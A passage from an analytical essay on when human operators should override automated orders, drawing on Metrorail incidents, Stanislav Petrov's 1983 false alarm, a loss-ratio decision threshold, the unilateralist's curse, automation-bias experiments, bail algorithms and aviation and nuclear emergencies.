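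Some experienced train operators admitted to the same reviewers that they had defied the ban on manual driving when their trains were not stopping well. The operator of T-111, who was new, obeyed it. He had the authority to stop, because a Metrorail rule required operators to stop the train if anyone, of any rank, instructed them to do something that endangered passengers. But when he reported the speed, the controller calmly told him to carry on. He did not know about the notice, so he could easily have mistaken a routine application of policy for an expert's opinion that his train was safe.

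It is debatable whether the third element of an emergency was present. The superintendent was on duty in the control centre and could have answered a question in seconds. But he believed he could allow manual driving only in an emergency, and his superiors had told him that a train at 75 mph should continue. The NTSB thought rigid management controls would have kept the controllers from acting even if they had fully understood the danger. That is plausible but unproven, because nobody asked the superintendent about T-111 in particular.

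### An override without an emergency

The opposite mistake occurred on the same line 29 years later. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Improper Vehicle Movement At or Near Shady Grove Station and Union Station* (2026) describes a train that was approaching Union Station in automatic mode on 28 March 2025, several minutes early. A controller working alone tried to radio the operator to slow down. When he got no reply, he cut off the train's speed commands, the signals that set its maximum speed, although this was not standard practice. The train stopped short of the platform.

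Eleven seconds later the operator switched to manual, used a procedure that releases the brakes when a train is receiving no speed commands, and drove 666 feet before the commands returned. Nobody was hurt.

This broke two rules. One required a controller's permission to change modes between stations, and the other required permission to move without speed commands. The operator knew both rules and admitted acting out of impatience while waiting for a clear radio channel on the last trip of the shift. They also admitted not checking for a train ahead. Metrorail took the operator off duty that afternoon and later provided refresher training.

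None of the three elements was present. Nobody was in danger on the stationary train, there was no deadline, and the operator only had to wait for the radio. The controller had stopped this train because of the timetable, but the operator did not know that. The override itself created the risk, because a loss of speed commands can also mean that the track ahead is occupied. Earlier the same week, a train had lost its speed commands near Shady Grove because another was standing at the platform.

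In 1996 controllers wanted manual mode so that operators could slow their trains, but in 2025 an operator used it to move a train that the system had stopped. A rule about manual mode itself is therefore a poor way to separate safe overrides from dangerous ones. A better rule for railways lets any operator stop a train on suspicion but requires permission to start it again. This rule would have let T-111's operator stop and forbidden the movement at Union Station, without anyone having to define an emergency. It suits railways because a stationary train is usually safe, though not in a tunnel full of smoke.

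### Who should declare it

The person at the scene usually notices trouble first and can act fastest. When she errs, it is typically because she sees only part of the situation. T-111's operator knew his speed but had almost certainly never driven in such weather, and he carried on. A more nervous operator might have stopped for a danger that did not exist. Leaving the declaration to individuals also makes safety depend on who is on duty, as the difference between the experienced operators and the newcomer shows.

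A supervisor can see more of the system, including the other trains that a sudden stop would affect. But he depends on what others report to him, and he is closer to the managers whose policy he would suspend. His typical error is to declare an emergency too late or not at all. The superintendent at Shady Grove said he had had "100 percent confidence in the system".

The remaining option is to fix measurable triggers in advance, so that nobody has to argue that a situation is an emergency or defend a personal judgement. After the collision, Metrorail ordered that no train should receive a speed command above 49 mph in bad weather. If one did, controllers had to have it stopped and driven manually to the next station. This rule would have stopped T-111 soon after it left Rockville. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1996), a letter to the transit authority's general manager, also asked for "unambiguous,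 clear guidelines" for recognising emergencies in which staff must stop trains.

Triggers typically fail by missing a danger their designers did not expect, and staff may then take the absence of a warning as reassurance. T-111 slid all the way past Twinbrook after a stretch where its limit was only 44 mph, so the new rule would not have been triggered there. A trigger based on two successive overruns by the same train would have been met at Rockville, before the train reached 75 mph. Triggers can also lapse through neglect. A board in the control room still displayed a system-wide limit of 59 mph on the night of the collision, but both controllers thought the November notice had made it meaningless.

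These methods can be combined, and the result depends heavily on whether one person needs another's consent. Suppose an officer recognises eight out of ten real emergencies, and her supervisor agrees with her in five of those eight. If she needs the supervisor's consent, she acts in five emergencies. If she can act alone, she acts in eight, and a trigger that catches one of the two she misses raises the total to nine.

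Letting officers act alone also causes more needless stops. Suppose they mistake 30 false alarms for real emergencies, and supervisors would have blocked 20 of the resulting stops. Officers acting alone would then deal with three more real emergencies but make 20 more needless stops. That is worthwhile on a railway, where a stop usually causes a delay of a few minutes. It may not be in a chemical plant, if each emergency shutdown itself risks killing someone.

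Requiring two people to agree is easier to justify for ending an emergency than for declaring one, because there is usually time to ask once a train has stopped. The operator can see the track immediately ahead, the controller knows where the other trains are, and either may have a good reason not to move.

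## How sure the officer must be that the machine is wrong

An officer in an emergency is rarely certain that the machine is wrong, and often has no time to become certain. How sure she needs to be depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. If obeying a wrong order would kill far more people than overriding a right one, even a small chance that the order is wrong justifies overriding it. If the reverse is true, she should obey even an order that she thinks is probably wrong.

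### The threshold

Let p be the chance that the order is wrong, A the loss from obeying a wrong order, and B the loss from overriding a right one. On average, obeying costs p × A and overriding costs (1 − p) × B. Overriding is the cheaper choice when p × A is greater than (1 − p) × B, which rearranges to:

p > B / (A + B)

Suppose a chemical plant's computer detects a gas leak outdoors and orders 100 people to stay in their building. The shift supervisor suspects that the leak is inside. If she is right, staying will kill all 100. If the computer is right, leading them out will kill five. She should therefore lead them out if the chance that the computer is wrong is above 5/(100 + 5), or about 4.8%. If she puts that chance at 10%, obeying would lead to 10 deaths on average and overriding to 4.5, so she should lead them out. At 3%, obeying would lead to 3 deaths on average and overriding to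 4.85, so she should keep them in.

With the losses swapped, an indoor leak would kill only the five people nearest to it, but an outdoor cloud would kill all 100 if they walked into it. The threshold rises to 100/105, or about 95.2%. A supervisor who is 90% sure that the computer is wrong should still obey it, because obeying would kill 4.5 people on average and overriding would kill 10.

Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so 1,000 deaths against 50 gives the same threshold as 100 against 5. A includes only the harm that an override would prevent. If leading people out would save only half of the 100 people, A is 50 and the threshold rises to 9.1%. B includes harm to people the officer cannot see, such as the crew of the other aircraft at Überlingen, and any damage to a rule that others rely on. An officer may also give B more weight if she thinks killing people by her own act is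 worse than letting them die because of a machine's order.

Under the formula, whether an officer should override depends on the threshold as well as her record. In the earlier example of 1,000 emergencies, five of the fourteen overrides were right, so an officer who wanted to override had about a 36% chance of being right. If all mistakes are equally serious, the threshold is 50% and she should obey. If the threshold is 4.8%, she should override, even though she will usually be wrong.

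### Waiting, and acts that can be undone

The officer can often obey while somebody checks. Suppose a colleague with a handheld detector can locate the leak in two minutes. If the leak is inside, ten people will die during those two minutes, but the supervisor can still save the other 90. If it is outside, the delay harms no one.

The choice is now between overriding at once and waiting, so the loss from waiting replaces A in the formula. The threshold for an immediate override becomes 5/(10 + 5), or about 33%. A supervisor who puts the chance of error at 20% should wait, because waiting leads to two deaths on average, compared with four from leading everyone out at once and 20 from obeying to the end. As the danger grows and delay becomes more deadly, the threshold falls back towards 4.8%. A less reliable detector would also make waiting less attractive.

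The threshold is also lower when the officer can undo the override. If the supervisor can bring people back indoors before the outdoor gas seriously harms anyone, B may fall from five deaths to the equivalent of 0.1, and the threshold falls to about 0.1%. This is why a railway can let any operator stop a train on suspicion. But an act that looks reversible may not be. For example, a pilot who shuts down an engine in flight may not be able to restart it.

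Reversibility already affects the sizes of A and B, so an officer who has estimated both carefully should not count it again. In practice, it is useful because it is easier to judge than a death toll. An officer who cannot estimate either loss can still see that firing is irreversible and that holding fire leaves the option of firing later.

### Why a reliable alarm for a rare event is usually false

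The officer also needs an estimate of p, and people easily get this wrong when the danger is rare. Suppose a real missile attack comes on one night in 10,000, and a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one quiet night in 100. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is only about 1%, because false alarms are far more common than attacks. People may conclude that it is 99% because they confuse it with the share of attacks the system detects.

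Suppose attacks come on 100 nights out of a million, and the system detects 99 of them. It also gives a false alarm on 9,999 of the 999,900 quiet nights. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms are real, so when an alarm sounds, the chance of an attack is about 1%. False alarms outnumber real ones because there are so many more quiet nights on which they can happen.

A second sensor with the same accuracy, whose errors are independent of the first's, changes the picture:

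| What the sensors show | Attack nights | Quiet nights | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sensor alarms, second not yet consulted | 99 | 9,999 | about 1% |
| Both sensors alarm | 98 | 100 | about 49.5% |
| First alarms, second stays silent | 1 | 9,899 | about 0.01% |

With these figures, if the first sensor raises an alarm and the second does not, the chance of attack returns to one in 10,000. Even if both raise an alarm, the chance is only about 50%.

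Much depends on whether the two sensors' errors are independent. Suppose sunlight causes half of the first sensor's false alarms and, whenever it does, also sets off the second sensor. Both sensors then give a false alarm on about 5,050 quiet nights instead of 100, and the chance of an attack when both sound is less than 2%. Repeated warnings from a single sensor are even weaker evidence, since one fault can produce them all.

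A second warning system can reveal that an alarm is false, as happened in one American case. In a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive, Robert Gates describes how William Odom telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at night to report a Soviet attack, which he later put at 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski waited for confirmation before calling the president. One minute before Brzezinski planned to make that call, Odom phoned again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Somebody had put military exercise tapes into the computer system.

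People should sometimes obey an alarm that is almost certainly false. A fire alarm may be false 99 times in 100, but leaving the building takes only a few minutes, while staying could kill people. B is then so much larger than A that the threshold for ignoring the alarm is above 99%.

### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the bunker south of Moscow from which the Soviet Union ran its early-warning satellites. Three weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) indicate that some senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike that year.

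Stanislav Petrov heard a siren and saw a red screen light up with the word "launch". He recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". About a minute later it reported a second missile, then a third, fourth and fifth, and the message changed from "launch" to "missile strike".

The satellites had probably detected sunlight reflected from clouds. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs the geometry. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 km up and viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, which its designers had chosen to reduce background light. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and the missile fields in Montana lined up. High clouds could then reflect sunlight that looked like the glare of a missile's exhaust, and the system counted more launches as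 different clouds caught the light. A Soviet commission reportedly blamed software that misread the signal in difficult lighting, which is compatible with this account.

Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the crew next checked the equipment and the software and found no malfunction. The operators watching the picture from the satellite's sensors could not see a launch.

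Petrov doubted the alert for several reasons. He thought a surprise attack unlikely, even in a tense year. He also knew that the system gave false alarms, and it had formally entered service only the previous December. He told the BBC that the alert was suspiciously strong too, because it had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks and he was not sure that was possible.

His best reason to doubt the alarm was that it showed only five missiles. His training had led him to expect hundreds in an American attack, according to Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. Suppose only one in 50 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while nine in ten false alarms would show so few. A report of five missiles would then lower the chance of attack from the 1% in the illustration above to about 0.02%.

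The lack of confirmation from ground radar was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), an Associated Press interview, includes it among the things that informed Petrov's decision. But the radars could detect missiles only well after launch. Forden and colleagues estimate that they gave up to 15 minutes' warning, while the satellites might give 30. In the first minutes the radars would have detected nothing whether or not missiles were on their way. The operators' view was available sooner but came from the same satellite, so it offered some protection against a software fault and less against sunlight that looked like a launch.

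Petrov told several interviewers that he had put the odds that the alert was false at about 50-50. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* quotes an interview with the journalist David Hoffman in which Petrov described "a funny feeling in my gut", and reports that he decided less than five minutes after the alert began.

Petrov gave different accounts of his motive. He told Shuster (2017), in *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War*, that he did not want to be responsible for starting a third world war. He told the Associated Press that he had no time to think about that and had to decide how reliable the computer's information was. The first account is about the losses and the second is about p. An officer who thinks the odds are even cannot decide from p alone, so some view of the losses probably influenced him, whether or not he put it into words.

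### What he told his superiors, and the reprimand

Petrov telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters, reported a system malfunction, and waited. He later told the BBC that after 23 minutes he realised nothing had happened.

By his own accounts, Petrov called his superiors and reported a malfunction, though some popular versions have him keeping the alarm from them. The BBC's article begins with that version, although it later describes his call, and Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action". The computer had also sent the alarm up the chain automatically, and Podvig thinks it reached the General Staff, followed by Petrov's assessment. So he did not conceal the alarm, but he may have concealed some doubt, since by his own account he thought there was an even chance of an attack when he reported a malfunction. Including his odds would have told his superiors more, but it might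 also have made them less likely to dismiss the alarm.

A few days later Petrov received an official reprimand. He told the BBC that it was for mistakes in the logbook, not for his decision. The Vintage News' *Because Stanislav Petrov reported a computer malfunction in 1983* (2018), a popular retelling, adds that General Yury Votintsev first praised his "correct actions" and promised him a reward, but that he was in trouble for leaving the incident out of the war diary. Petrov believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat for a system that the authorities had rushed into service. An unfilled log matters because later investigators depend on it, but this lapse did not hide the override from headquarters, because he had reported it by telephone.

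The sources disagree about whether Petrov broke protocol. The BBC calls his decision a breach of instructions, because the rules told him to rely on the computer's readouts. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical Russian account that draws on a retired general, Vasily Lata, holds that Petrov's duty was to report the alarm and that a higher command centre was supposed to analyse it. But Forden and colleagues state that Petrov's own centre was responsible for validating satellite warnings.

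If Forden and colleagues are right, Petrov had the authority to reject the machine's advice. If Lata is right, he exceeded his role by offering a judgement, but the higher centre still had both the alarm and his opinion of it. Neither version resembles sham compliance. The written instructions would show which version is right, but Podvig notes that there is almost no documentary evidence about Soviet nuclear incidents. PIR Center also complains that details of Petrov's story changed between interviews, so the finer points should be treated with caution.

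### Whether a launch would have followed

The BBC's article treats retaliation as almost certain if Petrov had confirmed the attack, but Podvig considers a catastrophe extremely unlikely. There were three more levels of command above Serpukhov-15, ending with the General Staff. If the General Staff had believed the alarm, the country's leaders could have issued a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but did not order a launch. They would then have waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Soviet planners had rejected launching on warning alone and had built forces meant to survive an attack and then retaliate.

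Other incidents support him. In January 1978 a radar commander ran a training program during an official's visit without telling his superiors, and its simulated Chinese attack reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The army command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact, and nobody began the procedure for a retaliatory launch. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet rocket forces an order to go on combat alert. All but one recognised the mistake and did not obey.

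Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and nuclear specialist, told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for the radars. Chatham House takes the middle position that Petrov's report calmed a situation which could have led to the preliminary command. This reading seems the most defensible, since Podvig himself says the threshold for a preliminary command was not prohibitively high. Such a command during the 1983 war scare would have been dangerous even if nobody intended to launch.

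Podvig's argument weakens Petrov's legend more than it weakens the justification for his decision. If leaders would have waited for explosions before retaliating, wrongly confirming the alarm would have done less harm than people suppose. But wrongly dismissing a real attack would also have done less harm, because the radars would have reported it within minutes and the surviving forces could still have retaliated. If both harms shrink in the same proportion, Petrov needed to be just as sure as before that the alarm was false.

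If a real attack and a false alarm were equally likely, Petrov needed only to think that a mistaken confirmation was worse than a mistaken dismissal. He had good reason to think so, because a mistaken confirmation could help start a war, while confirming a real attack would not have saved the people the missiles were about to hit. A Soviet general might have answered that a country whose officers hesitate cannot deter an attack. If so, a mistaken dismissal would do more harm, but probably still less than an accidental nuclear war.

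His 50-50 estimate is not obviously unreasonable either. With the illustrative sensor figures, an alarm means an even chance of attack if the estimated chance of an attack that night was one in 100 before the alarm. One in 100 is far too high for an ordinary night, but some Soviet officials in 1983 might have accepted it. If he had trusted the argument from five missiles more, he could have been much surer that the alarm was false.

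### The unilateralist's curse

An officer may meet the threshold and still be part of a group that overrides too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want the common good and can each take some step alone. Each member estimates the step's value, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic member's estimate determines whether the step is taken. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859 when many other people could have done so and had not.

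Suppose a machine gives a correct order, any one of 20 officers can override it, and each officer has an independent 2% chance of doing so by mistake. The chance that none of them overrides it is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so the chance of at least one mistaken override is about 33%.

The problem resembles the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction may have paid too much because she valued the item more highly than anyone else did (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*). A careful bidder therefore bids less than her own estimate. Similarly, an officer should ask what the evidence would suggest if everyone else in her position had decided against the override. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, where a typical error has size 1, each of two people should act only if she estimates the benefit to be above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1.

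Colleagues' inaction is good evidence only if they saw the same facts and judged them independently. At Shady Grove, several people did nothing about a train travelling at 75 mph, but they were all working under the same instruction, so their inaction gave the controller little evidence about whether the train was safe.

Where such calculations are impractical, Bostrom and colleagues suggest simpler norms, such as following existing laws and institutions, holding a vote, or acting only if one thinks that a majority of those able to act would approve. Petrov would have failed the last test, because he thought that his colleagues, all professional soldiers, would have raised the alarm. Bostrom and colleagues allow that the voters might include more than those able to act, and a vote that included everyone the missiles threatened would probably have gone in his favour. Petrov also could not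 settle the matter alone, since the higher centres could reject his assessment.

The argument applies differently when an override prevents an irreversible act. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also affects groups in which any member can block a plan. The most pessimistic member then decides, and good plans fail too often. The mathematics is the same, but the mistakes are not equally serious, because a mistaken refusal to launch a missile usually leaves time to reconsider and a mistaken launch does not.

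Having more officers who can object also makes it more likely that someone will stop a wrong order. If each officer has a 10% chance of recognising and stopping one, having 20 officers instead of one raises the chance that it is blocked from 10% to about 88%. It also raises the chance of blocking a right order from 2% to 33%. If obeying a wrong order kills 100 people and blocking a right one kills five, 20 officers do better than one as long as more than about 2% of orders are wrong. If obeying a wrong order kills five and blocking a right one kills 100, they do better only if more than about 89% of orders are wrong.

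A refusal can also be irreversible. A crew that declines to fire at an incoming missile may have no second chance, so in that case the 33% should count in full. The decision should depend on which mistake people can still correct, not on whether the officer acts or refuses.

Critics doubt that society needs less unilateral action. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history may not support their principle, since many dissidents and whistleblowers acted alone and did good. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may simply remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have helped by offsetting an excess of deference. If training and fear of punishment already make officers obey automated orders too readily, telling them to be warier of acting alone will lead to more deaths. Experiments are needed to find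 out how often officers wrongly obey and how often they wrongly override.

### Working it out beforehand

An obvious objection is that nobody can do this calculation in an emergency. Petrov had less than five minutes, with a siren sounding and a frightened crew. Bostrom and colleagues concede that people only approximate ideal reasoners, and that the full calculation may often be infeasible.

But engineers and managers can measure in advance how often an alarm is false, estimate the losses from each mistake, and find out which sensors fail together. They can then turn the results into instructions that a tired person can follow. The gas plant's rule might be "If two people smell gas indoors, leave, regardless of the computer's orders." A warning centre's might be "Treat a small launch reported by one satellite as unconfirmed until another kind of sensor detects it." Staff can rehearse these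 rules until they recognise the conditions without calculating anything.

Petrov's decision was partly of this kind. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that he had heard repeatedly that an American strike would be massive. He compared the screen with that expectation, and they did not match. He did not have to work out during the alarm how many missiles a rational enemy would fire.

The estimates need not be precise either. If B is five deaths and A might be anything from 50 to 200, the threshold lies between about 2.4% and 9.1%. An officer who thinks there is a 30% chance that the order is wrong should override it wherever the threshold falls in that range. The formula is little help to an officer who can't decide whether the chance is 4% or 6%, but near the threshold the wrong choice adds little to the expected loss.

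Preparation fails when the planners have misjudged the danger. A small strike meant to destroy command posts before the main attack would have looked much like the five missiles on Petrov's screen, and his training would have led him to dismiss it. The Soviet Union responded by improving the evidence instead of relying on the next officer's judgement. Forden and colleagues report that the following year it apparently began to use a satellite over the Atlantic as a backup, so that at least one of two very different views of the missile fields would always be free of reflections.

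## How well people judge when to override

To apply the threshold, an officer has to estimate the chance that the machine is wrong, and her estimate may be poor. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl described a kind of case that people should judge well. A formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor knows that he has just broken his leg and should ignore the formula.

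The broken leg is decisive because the formula leaves it out, nobody can doubt it, and it would keep almost anyone at home. Most extra facts are much weaker. Suppose the professor has a 90% chance of going out, which is odds of nine to one, and looks tired half as often on evenings when he goes out as on evenings when he stays in. If he looks tired tonight, the odds halve to 4.5 to one, or about 82%, so he will still probably go. If a broken leg is a thousand times rarer among people who go out than among people who stay in, the odds fall to nine to 1,000, or about 0.9%.

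Meehl expected broken-leg cases to be rare. An officer can misjudge them in two opposite ways, which De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) describe in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* as ends of a spectrum. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence against it, whether by acting on a false alarm or by failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a machine after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than the person.

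### Experiments on following a machine

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a robot through a building that seemed to be on fire. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led each volunteer to a conference room. On some trips it went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. While the volunteer sat behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had come in by.

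All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it navigate badly. The sample is small. Even if one person in ten would refuse, there would be about a 6% chance of all 26 following. Following the robot was also not clearly a mistake, since the back exit might have been a good way to avoid the smoke.

Follow-up studies with the rest of the 42 volunteers give better evidence of automation bias. When the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people did not leave by the safe route they had used to enter. Some headed for the room even though furniture blocked it, and others stood beside the robot.

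People do not defer like this in every setting. Georgia Tech reports that in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. In an online simulation, about 78% of participants ignored the robot and followed a crowd of animated characters running another way. The researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure in the smoky hallway. It was also almost the only source of guidance there.

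Holbrook, Holman and colleagues used a simulated drone mission in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. After a reminder that mistakes could kill children, they did this twelve times without being told whether their answers were right.

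| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed their identification when it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision about firing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

Participants in the online experiment rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 on a five-point scale and their own at 2.9. If the robot had been better, changing their answers would have been sensible. Their mistake was to assume without evidence that it was accurate, even though the researchers had programmed it to say in its introduction that it could make mistakes.

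People changed their first answers less often when those answers were right or when they had identified civilians. In the laboratory, those who kept their answers had started out about 66% confident, compared with 49% for those who changed them. Their confidence was therefore of some use, but the robot's random advice still made them much less accurate.

In both experiments, the machine could not do its job. An officer today is more likely to face a system that is usually right, which makes deference more reasonable and the occasional mistake harder to notice. Few experiments seem to have put people in realistic emergencies with current AI systems.

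*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study from November 2025, compared a robot adviser with a human one on military dilemmas in which saving more lives conflicted with moral principles. Many participants doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none described following its advice blindly. These answers are limited evidence of independent judgment, because people may not notice or admit how much a machine has influenced them. They may also distrust a machine's moral advice but trust what it detects. An automated order in an emergency usually depends on what the sensors detected, so Holbrook and colleagues' task is a closer match to that situation.

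### Hotline staff and bail judges

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that uses government records to score each case from 1 to 20. A score of 18 or more for a child's predicted risk of removal from home was close to an automated order to investigate, because staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave the case uninvestigated.

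For some time after the launch, faulty database queries returned zeros where the records held other values, so the program displayed some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff did. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the launch.

Staff corrected many of the mistakes. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the others. They also overrode 43% of the mandatory flags the program had raised by mistake, compared with 34% of all mandatory flags. That difference is modest, and staff still followed most of the mistaken flags.

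Judging staff against the program's corrected score assumes that this score was right. Home visits provide a partly independent check. Among investigations in the same band of displayed scores, social workers opened a case or provided services after more than half of those where the displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest. Social workers did not visit the families that staff had screened out, so those decisions remain untested.

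The staff had three advantages: they heard the caller, they could open the records that the program had misread, and they had done the job for years without a score. If the program counted no earlier reports about a family but the file listed four, the staff knew an important fact that the program had missed, and they had good reason to override its score.

Bail judges did much worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in a large American city who saw an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant. By law, they had to base their decisions on the risk that the defendant would miss court or commit another crime.

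Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. To estimate this, the researchers used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would detain, and the later conduct of those defendants helped the researchers estimate how similar people would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, they estimated how many would have misbehaved if the algorithm had chosen which 70% to release. Comparing at the same release rate separates skill at judging risk from a preference for leniency.

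About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. On average, their overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues kept these main findings when they published the study in a journal in 2025.

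Both groups of judges knew things that the algorithm did not. The better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else on bail had been arrested for a serious violent crime, although this gave them almost no information about the defendant in front of them.

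Most of the other research that Angelova and colleagues cite has similar findings. Hiring managers who often overrode a test ended up with worse recruits, and when doctors departed from a guideline on irregular heartbeats, they usually had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients do, possibly because they know more.

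The hotline and bail findings are compatible, because people can be good at catching a faulty program's errors and still reduce accuracy when they override a working one. De-Arteaga and colleagues looked mainly at a program with a fault, and at staff who could see the correct records. They did not establish that staff were right to override scores that the program had calculated properly. Angelova and colleagues looked at every override of a working algorithm and measured what defendants went on to do.

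The value of letting staff override the machine then depends on how often it is faulty. Suppose overrides cause 20 extra mistakes per 1,000 decisions while the machine works, and prevent 180 per 1,000 while it is faulty. If all mistakes are equally serious, overrides reduce the total only if the machine is faulty more than 10% of the time. If staff could recognise faults and override only then, overrides would reduce the total however rare the faults were.

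### How fear of blame affects overrides

An officer's decision to obey may reveal little about what she believes. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. A recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that the recommendations changed decisions in Kentucky even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same, so the judges had learned nothing new about the defendant. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision, and blame is plausibly one of them. A judge who releases somebody on a program's recommendation can point to the program if the person commits a crime.

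De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which accountability reduced automation bias, but elections had a less helpful effect on the bail judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and the rate of misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

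One likely reason is that voters hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but not about a detained defendant who would not have committed one. The controller at Shady Grove had a similar problem. If he had stopped the train, there would have been no accident to justify his disobedience. Staff in that position may obey orders they think are wrong, so a low rate of overrides is poor evidence that they trust the machine.

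### Three emergencies

Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania wrongly overrode an automatic safety system on 28 March 1979. A relief valve in the reactor's cooling system had stuck open, and water was escaping through it. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically to replace the water. Within another three minutes, the operators had stopped one pump and cut the flow from the other to a small fraction.

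They did this because the water level was rising in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the system's pressure. They had been trained never to let that tank fill completely, because they would lose control of the pressure. They concluded that the system had too much water, but steam elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the tank while the reactor ran short of it.

Several readings should have made them doubt this conclusion. Pressure was falling, which does not fit a system with too much water. The pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, but they put that down to an existing leak. A panel light suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. More than two hours passed before anybody closed a backup valve, and about half the core melted. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the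 accident would have been relatively minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

Flight controllers for the space shuttle Challenger had less time on mission STS-51-F in July 1985. According to NASA's *STS-51F National Space Transportation System Mission Report*, both temperature readings for a pump on engine 1 went above the safety limit 5 minutes and 43 seconds after lift-off, and the engine's computer shut the engine down. At 8 minutes and 13 seconds, one of the two sensors on engine 3 gave a high reading. If the other had done the same, the computer would have shut down a second engine.

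Jenny Howard, the engineer watching the engines, saw the same pattern of sensor failure that had preceded the first shutdown. An overheating pump should heat both of its sensors, but only one reading had gone high. Mission control told the crew to set the engine limits to "inhibit", which stopped the computer from shutting down an engine because of such readings. Challenger reached orbit, and engineers later blamed the sensors for the high readings on both engines.

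The controllers were taking a risk, since an overheating pump can break apart and destroy the vehicle. They tried to keep automatic shutdown available whenever the shuttle could reach a runway without the engine. The override may have prevented less harm than people think. One controller said afterwards that the shuttle had always had an acceptable place to land. A second shutdown would probably have led to an emergency landing that was dangerous but not certain to kill the crew.

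The crew of Lufthansa flight 1829 had longer to investigate. On 5 November 2014, their Airbus A321 pitched its nose down over northern Spain and lost 4,000 feet before they regained control (BFU, 2015). Airbus computers lower the nose when sensors indicate that the wing is meeting the air at too steep an angle and may stall. Two of the aircraft's three sensors had apparently frozen in place. Because those two agreed, the computers rejected the third, which was working.

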